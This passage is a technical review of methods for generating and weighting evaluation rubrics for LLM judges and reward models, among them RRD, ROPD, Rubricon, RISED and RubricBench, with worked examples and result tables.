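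### Counting one quality twice

Merging overlapping criteria shortens the rubric and can also change which answer wins. Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Reply A gives the correct deadline in two sentences. Reply B explains inspections, deductions and reminder letters at length but gets the deadline wrong.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
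| States the correct deadline | 3 | met | unmet |
| Explains the process in detail | 2 | unmet | met |
| Covers the subject thoroughly | 2 | unmet | met |
| Score | 7 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

Reply B wins, although the rubric gives the deadline more weight than any other criterion. The last two criteria describe nearly the same quality, so B gets credit for it twice. If a developer merges them into one criterion with weight 2, A scores 3/5 (0.60) and B scores 2/5 (0.40).

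Induction can easily produce overlapping criteria, because a model may describe the same quality differently for each pair of answers. Comparing the wording catches some of these overlaps. But two criteria can be worded quite differently and still be met by the same answers, as "cites several sources" and "is at least five paragraphs long" might be. Finding these overlaps requires comparing the two criteria's verdicts on the same set of answers.

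Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do this with Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They compare the problem to a doctor reading two blood tests that both detect inflammation. If both are raised, the doctor shouldn't count them as two independent signs of disease.

Their analysis gives an upper limit on how often a weighted rubric picks the wrong answer. Let μ be a list of numbers showing how strongly each criterion's verdicts tend to favour the better answer. Let w be the weights, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the errors of each criterion vary and how far they vary together. If every criterion points the right way on average and its errors are well behaved, then:

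P(wrong answer) ≤ exp( −½ (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw) )

The limit falls when the criteria are more informative and rises when their errors are more positively correlated. In the simplest case, where m criteria are equally informative and equally noisy and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, they are equivalent to only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty criteria are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 2.

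### Splitting broad criteria and weighting the results

RRD makes a separate rubric for each prompt. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes an initial list of criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. The method discards new criteria that duplicate existing ones and stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

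The method doesn't use preference labels to determine whether meeting a criterion makes an answer better or worse. Instead, it assumes that GPT-4o writes better answers than the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and rejects any criterion that favours the smaller model. Shen and colleagues warn that this can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and recommend switching off or replacing the filter then. If splitting goes too far, the criteria may describe quirks of the eight samples.

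The last step sets the weights. The best weights depend on μ, which can't be estimated without preference labels. But a judge can apply all the criteria to unlabelled answers and record which verdicts tend to go together. The method estimates Σ from this record and sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a column of ones. This transformation, known as whitening, removes the correlations and then treats all the resulting directions as equally important.

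If two criteria have a correlation of 0.9 and all criteria vary equally, the formula gives each of the two about 0.73 times the weight of an uncorrelated criterion. Together they count 1.45 times as much as that criterion, instead of twice as much. The correction is only partial, because ten nearly identical criteria would still count about 3.2 times as much. In the deposit example, these weights would still favour Reply B, by 1.45 to 1, because they don't reflect how much the deadline matters.

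Whitening reduces the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated, even when the criteria measure different things. Good writers tend to be both accurate and well organised, for example, so verdicts on accuracy and organisation may be correlated without counting the same quality twice.

With GPT-4o writing the criteria and judging the answers, accuracy was as follows:

| Source of criteria and weights | JudgeBench, % | Human choices from Chatbot Arena, % |
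|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Prompt only | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| RRD, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Better criteria account for most of the improvement. On JudgeBench, correlation-aware weights beat the model's own weights by 0.9 points, only about three of the 350 pairs. The advantage is more convincing on the roughly 10,000 choices from Chatbot Arena, and it also appeared on both benchmarks with a Llama judge.

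The choice of sample answers mattered more than the weights. The main experiments used four answers each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3% with answers from GPT-4o alone, and to 60.3% with answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Weak or similar answers apparently don't reveal which criteria are too broad.

### Learning weights from close calls

Sun and colleagues do use preference labels to set the weights. Their method builds one large bank of criteria and learns which of them to apply to each prompt. The method is named after the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends mainly on the examples closest to it.

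For a prompt x and two answers a and b, the method calculates a margin:

F(x, a, b) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

- **zᵢ** is the judge's comparison of the two answers on criterion i. It is 1 if only a passes, −1 if only b passes and 0 if both or neither do. The judge also says which answer is better on that criterion, which adds or subtracts 0.25.
- **wᵢ** is the criterion's general importance. It is the same for every prompt and can't be negative.
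- **αᵢ(x)** shows how relevant the criterion is to this prompt. A small neural network, the selector, calculates it from the words in the prompt and sets most values to exactly zero.

A positive margin favours answer a. For the tenant's question, the selector might give the deadline criterion 0.7 and the detail criterion 0.3, with importance weights of 2 and 1. If Reply A does better on the deadline (z = 1.25) and Reply B does better on detail (z = −1.25), the margin is 0.7 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1 × 1.25, or about 1.4, which favours Reply A. The selector's only input is the prompt, so the criteria can't be tailored to either answer.

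Training adjusts the selector and the weights together so that the margin is positive for the preferred answer in each pair. A penalty discourages the selector from choosing two similarly worded criteria for the same prompt, which limits double counting.

After each round, the method collects the pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. For each pair, a language model writes a hard negative, an answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one in some important way. The method then picks the inferior answer, which may be the original rejected one, that comes closest to beating the preferred answer, and a model proposes new criteria to separate the two. Nobody checks that a hard negative is actually worse, and if it isn't, the new criterion describes a difference unrelated to quality.

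Pruning keeps the bank from growing indefinitely. A criterion stays if it has a high weight, the selector uses it often, or it helps with the difficult pairs. The method then removes near-duplicates and keeps the more useful version. After three rounds the bank held about 1,000 criteria, 86 of them in active use. A judge applies the six most relevant criteria to each new prompt.

Sun and colleagues report that this brought accuracy on RubricBench to within 0.3 points of human-written rubrics. Weighting the same six criteria equally lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, twice as much as dropping the contrastive question did. Leaving out the hard negatives lowered it by 3.8 points.

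This seems to conflict with Qian and colleagues' finding that changing how verdicts were combined changed accuracy by no more than two points. A likely explanation is that their criteria were written for each prompt and were mostly relevant. When six criteria come from a shared bank, some may barely apply, and equal weights count those as much as the important ones.

### Who made the choices

A rubric fitted to choices can reflect only the preferences of whoever or whatever made them. The datasets behind these methods differ widely in this respect:

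| Dataset | Who or what chose | How the choices became a label |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Three to five people per pair | Average of the three closest scores, rounded |
| AlpacaEval | Four people per pair | Majority vote, with ties broken at random |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Highest-scoring answer against the lowest |
| Medical and science questions in OpenRubrics | Two reward models | Best-ranked answer against the worst |
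| Instruction-following tasks in OpenRubrics | Automatic checks | Answers that pass every check against those that don't |

Xie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both learned from HelpSteer3, so people made the choices behind their main results. Wang and Xiong took their main set of rules from UltraFeedback, and Roy and colleagues' 20 criteria, distilled from 3,151 candidates, also come from it. GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, so those criteria explain GPT-4's preferences. Some probably match what experts value, because GPT-4 learned from human judgments, but others may be particular to GPT-4, and a criterion could fit its labels well in either case.

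The papers' wording can obscure this. Roy and colleagues describe their input as human preference data, and Liu and colleagues describe their filter as a check against human labels. For the medical questions, however, Liu and colleagues' filter compares one model's verdict with a ranking by two other models, so a rubric can pass without any doctor having judged an answer.

Xie and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the source of the labels. They induced one rubric from human choices and another from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the two rubrics averaged 84.6% and 84.4% on the same benchmarks. With the two stronger judges, the rubric from human choices scored about one point higher. But the benchmarks test general chat, reasoning, coding and safety, where GPT-4 and ordinary annotators probably agree on most pairs, so the result is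 weak evidence about specialist fields in which an expert would overrule both.

Wang and Xiong found that rules learned from human experts' choices in MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, agreed with the experts' labels more often than rules learned from UltraFeedback agreed with GPT-4's labels. The two datasets also contain different questions, so the source of the labels may not explain the gap.

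Human labels aren't necessarily expert labels either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) explains that annotators had to meet a higher standard for the specialised parts of the dataset than for the general part, which Xie and colleagues used. Averaging the three closest scores also reduces noise but discards dissent. If two of the five people judging a pair notice a subtle error, their scores may be left out.

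Even ordinary users can differ enough to need separate criteria. Findeis and colleagues induced one set of criteria for each of two Chatbot Arena users, from 9 and 12 choices. Each set helped a judge predict its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so the good fit to each user's own choices is weak evidence. The poor transfer still suggests that pooled labels would have suited neither user.

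A developer who wants to learn an expert's criteria therefore needs that expert's choices. Guo and colleagues' method uses 30 pairs and Xie and colleagues' uses 70, so one person can label enough for either method, plus more for testing.

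## Learning criteria from reference answers and teacher-model responses

Many question sets include one good answer per question but no expert comments or second answer for comparison. Where no good answer exists, a developer can have a stronger model write one. A language model can turn either kind of answer into a rubric, though the rubric may treat one author's habits as requirements.

### Turning one answer into a checklist

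Gunjal and colleagues gave a model a question and its reference answer and asked it for 7 to 20 weighted criteria. The criteria had to reflect the expert knowledge in the answer and cover several aspects of quality, including likely mistakes. A judge also had to be able to apply them without seeing the reference. The medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so most are close to the minimum of 7.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The model turned this into seven criteria:

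| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit | 4 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risks | −1 |

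Any good reply should probably explain the partial correction. But the reference answer never derives the 150 mEq from the 780, so both the calculation and the dose may be one author's way of handling the case. A reply that recommended a different cautious dose without first calculating the full amount would lose 13 of the 22 points, even if doctors considered it just as safe.

Some reference answers contain very little to learn from. For a chemistry question about boric acid, the whole reference is one sentence saying that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric again has seven criteria, so most of them must come from the question and the model's own knowledge. One criterion, with a weight of 4, requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word in the question that is apparently a mistake for "emulsifiers". A reply that asked what the word meant could therefore lose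 points.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether reference answers help by training a model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards. They then used the physicians' criteria to score its replies to 1,000 other prompts.

| Training method | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers directly | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall rating, with the reference answer for comparison | 31.7 |
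| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 34.8 |
| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9 |

A model-written rubric leads to a score 3.9 points higher when the model has the reference answer. The lead over the physicians' rubrics is too small to mean much, since what appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2% in another experiment. Using a better model to generate the rubrics can also partly make up for missing reference answers. Rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2% without them.

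The reference answers may be far from ideal. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubricon* that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on HealthBench's own expert rubrics. This may help explain why imitating expert answers worked poorly. Deriving a rubric from an answer depends less on the answer's quality, because even a mediocre answer can show which topics a reply should cover.

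Tkachenko and colleagues also tried having a model compare other answers with an expert's reference and turn any flaws it found into criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, which risks penalising other correct answers.

### Pooling criteria from several models

If one answer and one model give a narrow rubric, a developer can use more answers and more models. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following.

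In Li and colleagues' method, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each draft a rubric from a prompt, a reference response, and general principles for good criteria. They include the reference response because criteria written from the prompt alone are often generic or barely relevant to real answers. Another model call then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.

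The last step makes the rubric harder. A model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. A check that code is correct might become a check that it handles an unusual input within a set running time. The finished medical and writing rubrics have more than 30 criteria on average, and the large model Qwen3-235B scores only about 0.6 on them.

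Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from each stage and tested it on two medical benchmarks:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, prompt only | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference response and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every step helps a little. The reference response and the principles were added in the same step, so the table can't show which of them was responsible for the 2.9-point gain. In the last step, the method picks the two top answers by their scores on the draft rubrics, so it may miss an answer that is excellent in a way none of the drafts cover.

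Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts. Training on the new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Some of this gain probably comes from using newer models to write the rubrics, since GPT-4o wrote the originals.

Neither group had much success with criteria that penalize mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving them out made no difference to scores. Li and colleagues found that including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to judges applying negative criteria inaccurately. A good answer also contains few clues about the mistakes other answers will make.

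### Criteria from survey articles

Pooling models does not add expert knowledge. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) obtains it inexpensively from survey articles, in which researchers summarise the literature on a topic.

One dataset starts from about 54,000 survey articles in leading journals and conferences. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a question and a reference answer from each section with enough citations. It then wrote one set of criteria from the question and the reference answer, and another from the question alone. It merged the two sets, ranked the criteria by importance, and kept up to eight per question. About 61% of the final criteria came from the survey articles. The dataset has 21,400 questions in 75 fields and 160,000 criteria.

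Thirty-one people with PhD-level expertise rated a sample of the criteria and thought 87% deserved at least a sentence in an answer. Criteria written from the question alone did almost as well on this measure, so the surveys added little to relevance, but they did reduce errors. The experts rejected 11% of the criteria written without a survey as empty, unclear or wrong, the highest rate of any version, and some of these required papers that don't exist. The ratings measure only precision, because nobody asked the experts what the rubrics had missed.

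The experts also chose between pairs of answers, and they agreed with each other 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with them 71% of the time when it only picked the better answer, and 74% when Yifei and colleagues added the rubric. The 74% comes from a score that combines the model's own preference with the rubric. The model sees each pair in both orders, and an answer earns four points each time the model prefers it, plus zero to four points for each criterion. Adding the rubric closed only about a quarter of the gap to human agreement.

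Some criteria ask for one specific source, such as a 2015 paper linking endometriosis to heart disease. The best system tested failed to fully meet 89% of these citation criteria. Some failures may be real gaps, but the survey's author had to choose one paper when another could often have supported the same point.

Longer answers also score higher, because the criteria reward added content and never penalise padding. Without the 250-word limit, the best system's answers grew from about 270 words to 1,430, and their rubric coverage rose from 76% to 85%.

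### Comparing a teacher's answers with the student's

A reference answer doesn't show where a particular student model falls short. Because GRPO compares the student's answers with each other, a criterion that they all meet or all miss provides no training signal. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore write the rubric from both the teacher's answers and the student's current answers.

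In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher by getting feedback on its own answers. This usually requires the teacher's probability for each word, which companies with closed models rarely provide. Hong and colleagues' method, Rubric-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), needs only the teacher's text.

For each prompt, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. A model reads all twelve and writes one rubric with 4 to 12 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5. It is told to favour qualities that most of the teacher's answers have and most of the student's lack, and to give more weight to qualities that the teacher's answers share. Where the teacher's answers take different approaches, the criterion must accept any valid one. The model must not write criteria such as "uses the same method as the teacher".

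A judge then receives the question, the rubric and one student answer. Its input doesn't include the teacher's answers or identify who wrote the student answer. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. All eight student answers get the same rubric, so differences in score can't come from different criteria. GRPO updates the student, and later rubrics reflect the updated student's mistakes. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 was the teacher, rubric writer and judge, and the student was the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

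Hong and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a number theory problem that comes down to whether 2024 can divide n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 for some whole number n. The first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even because it is a product of consecutive numbers. Adding 1 makes it odd, and an even number like 2024 can't divide an odd number, so there is no solution. Answer A factorises the expression but never completes the argument about odd and even numbers. Answer B makes up a derivation and guesses 337.

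| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | met | met |
| Explains that an odd number can't be a multiple of 2024 | 5 | unmet | unmet |
| Factorises the expression correctly | 4 | met | unmet |
| Argues coherently from step to step | 5 | met | unmet |
| Contains no invented claims or guesses | 3 | met | unmet |
| Score | 22 | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

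A judge that gave each answer a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55, so the rubric separates the partly correct answer from the invented one much more clearly. But the rubric gives Answer A 0.77 even though it lacks the central argument, and it gives Answer B five points for a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues say that every rubric has a heavily weighted criterion that checks whether the final answer is correct, but in this example that criterion only checks whether the response gives a final answer.

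### How much the teacher's answers contribute

Hong and colleagues trained the student with several versions of the method and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition:

| Basis for the reward | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.17 |
| Teacher's overall score, no rubric | 62.50 |
| Rubric from the prompt only | 60.79 |
| Rubric from the prompt and the teacher's answers | 61.39 |
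| Rubric from the prompt and the student's answers | 62.25 |
| Rubric from the student's answers and one teacher answer | 47.08 |
| Rubric from the student's answers and four teacher answers (ROPD) | 65.02 |

The rubric based only on the teacher's answers did slightly worse than the teacher's overall score without a rubric, so breaking the judgment into criteria brought no benefit by itself, even with good answers to draw them from. With only 30 problems, however, the overall score and the three partial rubrics are too close to rank, since they are all within two percentage points of each other. The full method's lead of 2.5 points over the overall score also amounts to less than one problem.

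The drop to 47.08% is too large to dismiss in this way. Adding a single teacher answer gave a far worse result than using the student's answers alone, probably for the same reason that the bicarbonate rubric was too narrow. A rubric based on one answer penalises students who solve the problem differently. With four answers, the model writing the rubric can identify which steps vary.

The advantage of combining both kinds of answers is less certain than it looks in the table, because Hong and colleagues wrote the prompt-only and teacher-only rubrics once, before training, while the full method keeps writing new ones as the student changes. Part of the 3.6-point gain over the teacher-only rubric may come from updating the rubrics. Two smaller design choices also seemed to matter. Writing a separate rubric for each student answer lowered the result to 61.25%, and telling the judge who wrote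 each answer lowered it to 61.75%.

Mathematics answers can be checked, so Hong and colleagues could test directly whether the rubric rewards correct work. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the rubric scored the correct one higher about 90% of the time. The teacher assigned the correct one a higher probability only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These figures are for answers from students trained with ROPD, whose wording had moved first towards the teacher's and then away from it. For the untrained student's answers, the figures were 86% and 66%, a much smaller gap.

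In a separate comparison, Hong and colleagues used an open model as the teacher so they could also train a student on the teacher's word probabilities. That student solved 47.92% of the AIME problems, compared with 63.33% for ROPD.

Nobody can test a rubric for open-ended work against correct answers in this way. On HealthBench, ROPD raised the student's score from 83.32% to 84.92%, compared with 84.52% for training on the teacher's overall score. Hong and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

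### The strong-weak edge

The comparison between teacher and student in ROPD takes place inside the model that writes the rubric, so nobody measures how well each criterion separates the two sets of answers. Tkachenko and colleagues measure this directly, building on the filter that Shen and colleagues used to reject criteria favouring a weaker model. For a criterion c, they define the strong-weak edge as:

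e(c) = (average pass rate of the stronger model's answers) − (average pass rate of the weaker model's answers)

They use five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge checks each answer three times. If GPT-5.1 passes 12 of its 15 checks and Llama passes 3 of its 9, the edge is the difference in pass rates, 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. An edge near zero means the criterion doesn't separate the models, and a negative edge means the weaker model meets it more often. This assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which may not be true.

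Their method, Rubricon, begins with five draft rubrics and selects the one with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria in four steps:

1. Gap filling takes useful criteria from the four drafts that were not selected.
2. Prompt coverage splits the prompt into separate requirements and adds a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't fully check.
3. Negative probing looks for loopholes. A model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A second model sees only the question and that answer and lists its defects, which become new criteria if the rubric doesn't cover them.
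4. Completeness probing looks for omissions. A model writes a good answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer lists what is still missing.

Pruning then removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that, according to a model, an evasive or weak answer could meet. The method runs the adding and pruning steps twice.

The cut-off is crude because there are so few sample answers. If all three Llama answers meet a sound criterion and one of the five GPT-5.1 answers fails it, the edge is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the criterion is deleted because of one poor answer from the stronger model.

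Pruning worked well for a question about a friend who has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and can hardly breathe. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers with the generated rubric and with a physician's rubric. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for the first draft of the generated rubric, but fell to 0.42 after the steps that added criteria. One new criterion penalised answers that diagnosed anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, with certainty, so it favoured an answer saying that this "could be anaphylaxis" over a more direct one that the physician's rubric scored higher. Pruning removed that criterion because its edge was too low, along with six others that weak answers could easily meet, and the correlation rose to 0.93. With only eight answers, a few changes in rank can change these correlations a lot.

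### Which steps improve agreement with experts

Tkachenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on four benchmarks with expert rubrics, covering professional, consumer and medical questions. Averaged over the four, the correlation changed as follows:

| Stage | Correlation with expert rubrics | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
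| After gap filling | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| After prompt coverage | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Selecting a draft by its strong-weak edge barely helped. The largest single gain came from negative probing, which doesn't use the edge. Pruning also helped, but it combines the edge with a model's judgment of which criteria are too easy, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

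Coverage alone doesn't explain the improvement. A rubric that simply combined all five drafts had 103 criteria, but its correlation was 0.402, lower than that of the finished rubric, which had only 32 criteria.

The best competing method, Shen and colleagues' RRD, scored 0.393. Rubricon's lead is consistent across the four benchmarks but small, and on one of them, which has only 28 tasks, it is well within the margin of error. Rubricon and the best alternative performed about equally on RubricBench, matching 59.8% and 59.3% of people's choices.

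The training results favour Rubricon more clearly. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on its rubrics scored 73.9% on unseen HealthBench prompts under the physicians' criteria, compared with 70.8% for the same model trained on RRD's rubrics. The Rubricon-trained model also scored higher when two other judge models graded the same answers. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review every generated rubric.

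### Criteria from successful and failed attempts

The outcome of many agent tasks shows which attempt is better, whereas pairing a strong model with a weak one only suggests which answer is better. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) extracted criteria from agents' attempts to shop online, query databases, use everyday apps and complete household tasks in a text-based simulation.

Wang and colleagues started with attempts by a small, partly trained model. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled behaviours in each attempt, such as repeating an action that had just failed. Grouping about 1,150 labels by meaning reduced them to 59 criteria. Most of the attempts had failed, so the list described mistakes much better than good work. They then added attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, and more from the small one. The list grew to 82 criteria and included more of the behaviours that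 lead to success.

Wang and colleagues found it difficult to extract criteria directly from successful attempts. A failed attempt often contains the same mistake several times, so a model can count mistakes and report the most frequent ones. But a successful attempt may include detours and pointless actions, and the outcome alone doesn't show which steps mattered.

Their solution is to work backwards from the step that achieved the goal. The model identifies what had to be true for that step to work, finds the nearest earlier step that made it true, and discards everything in between. It repeats this until it reaches the beginning. Suppose an agent has to put a hot mug on a side table. Putting it there completes the task only if the mug is hot, so the microwave step stays, as does picking up the mug. If the agent also opened a drawer for no reason, the model discards that step. The model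 then describes the remaining steps in general terms and extracts one to three criteria.

This works because each action in such a task depends on earlier ones. A medical reply or an essay has no comparable chain of actions, so the same technique may not show which sentences make it good.

Wang and colleagues use their criteria to choose which attempts to train on and to give the model hints during training, but the reward still comes from the task itself. They argue that this makes an incomplete list of criteria less harmful, because a missing criterion may make two attempts look more alike than they are, whereas a gap in the reward would leave the agent with no incentive to learn the missing behaviour. On three of the four kinds of task, excluding the apps, their method raised a small model's average success rate to 54.2%, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training and 53.0% for the best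 alternative.

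## Comparing induced criteria with criteria that experts wrote

If experts have already written a rubric for a task, a developer can compare it with the induced one, criterion by criterion. Yoshida and colleagues had a model rate the overlap from 0 to 10. RubricBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, counts matching criteria instead. It also measures how much the choice of rubric matters when a judge picks the better of two answers.

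### Coverage, unmatched rate and F1

Zhang and colleagues split both rubrics into single criteria. A language model then decides whether each generated criterion is equivalent to one of the human criteria, meaning that it would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Three measures follow:

- coverage = human criteria with at least one match / all human criteria
- unmatched rate = generated criteria with no match / all generated criteria
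- F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision), where precision is 1 − unmatched rate

F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, so it is low if either of them is low.

Suppose someone asks for a one-day walking tour of Lisbon for their grandparents. An expert writes five criteria: the tour has regular rest stops, avoids steep hills, fits into one day, gives the distance between stops, and passes public toilets. An induced rubric has eight:

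| Induced criterion | Matching expert criterion |
|---|---|
| Schedules regular breaks for sitting down | Regular rest stops |
| Allows time to rest after every walk | Regular rest stops |
| Can be completed in a day | Fits into one day |
| Is suitable for older people | none |
| Gives the opening hours of each sight | none |
| Includes at least three museums | none |
| Recommends a restaurant for lunch | none |
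| Uses headings | none |

Two of the five expert criteria have a match, so coverage is 40%. Three of the eight induced criteria match an expert criterion, and two of those three match the same one, on rest stops. Precision is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%, the unmatched rate is 62.5%, and F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.375 / 0.775, or 0.39. "Is suitable for older people" does not count as a match because it is much vaguer than the expert's criteria on hills and rest stops.

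### How RubricBench was made

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, which Zhang and colleagues selected from three existing collections: HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. Most pairs in such collections are easy, so they kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways:

- The prompt combines several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents has to avoid jargon even if nobody says so.
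- The worse answer looks better. It is at least 1.5 times as long, has more elaborate formatting, or sounds more confident or professional.
- The final answer alone doesn't settle which response is better. To find these cases, they had judge models explain their verdicts and kept pairs where the reasoning contained at least two different kinds of error.

General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding and science about 24% each, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7%.

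Nine annotators, who were practitioners in the relevant fields and doctoral students in computer science or related subjects, wrote the human rubrics. They saw only the prompt, so they couldn't tailor a criterion to either answer. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6. Two people each wrote a version independently, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only what both agreed on and removing anything subjective or inessential. The result is a list of core requirements that the annotators didn't intend to be exhaustive.

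### The gap between generated and human rubrics

Zhang and colleagues tested the same judges without a rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote from the prompt, and with the human rubric. These are some of the results:

| Judge | No rubric, % | Own rubric, % | Human rubric, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
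| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a rubric, two of these judges do worse than guessing, because so many of the worse answers look better. Most judges score between 54% and 60% with their own rubrics, and most score about 85% with human rubrics. The problem is mainly in the rubrics, since people also did much worse with rubrics written by a model. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's.

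Extra computation made little difference to accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Repeatedly revising the rubric changed accuracy by at most about one point. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt. GPT-5.4, a newer judge that Sun and colleagues tested, still scored only 60.3% with its own rubrics.

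Comparing the criteria directly shows how much the generated rubrics miss. The table covers five published ways of prompting a model for a rubric:

| Method | Average number of criteria | Coverage, % | Unmatched, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 24.8 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 38.3 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 31.5 |
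| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 38.2 |

Even the longest rubrics, with three times as many criteria as a typical human-written rubric, miss about half of the human criteria. CheckEval has the best coverage, probably because people wrote the general criteria it starts from. But rubrics with better coverage did not always give more accurate verdicts. CheckEval also has the best F1, yet with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, its rubrics gave 53.8% accuracy and OpenRubrics' gave 57.8%.

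All of these rubrics come from the prompt alone, so the figures for Auto-Rubric and OpenRubrics don't include anything those methods learn from preference pairs. The table therefore provides a baseline for induction but little evidence about induction itself. Methods that learn from models' answers have barely beaten that baseline. Rubricon stayed just under 60% on RubricBench, and Sun and colleagues' re-implementation of RRD reached 57.6%, slightly less than the 59.0% that the same judge achieved with its own rubrics.

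### When the right answer is that it can't be done

One RubricBench prompt asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database that works quite differently, and requires the code to handle all cases. No short program can do this. Response A is a partial converter presented as complete. Response B is a converter for a defined subset of SQL, with a note that full coverage is unrealistic.

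The human rubric requires an answer to acknowledge that "all cases" is unrealistic, state which cases it supports and which it leaves out, and implement the cases it supports. B wins under this rubric. The generated rubric requires a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned, and also requires the answer to handle "all cases". The judge prefers A under this rubric because B admits that it doesn't handle all cases.

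Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it penalises the reply that asks and favours one that assumes 3%.

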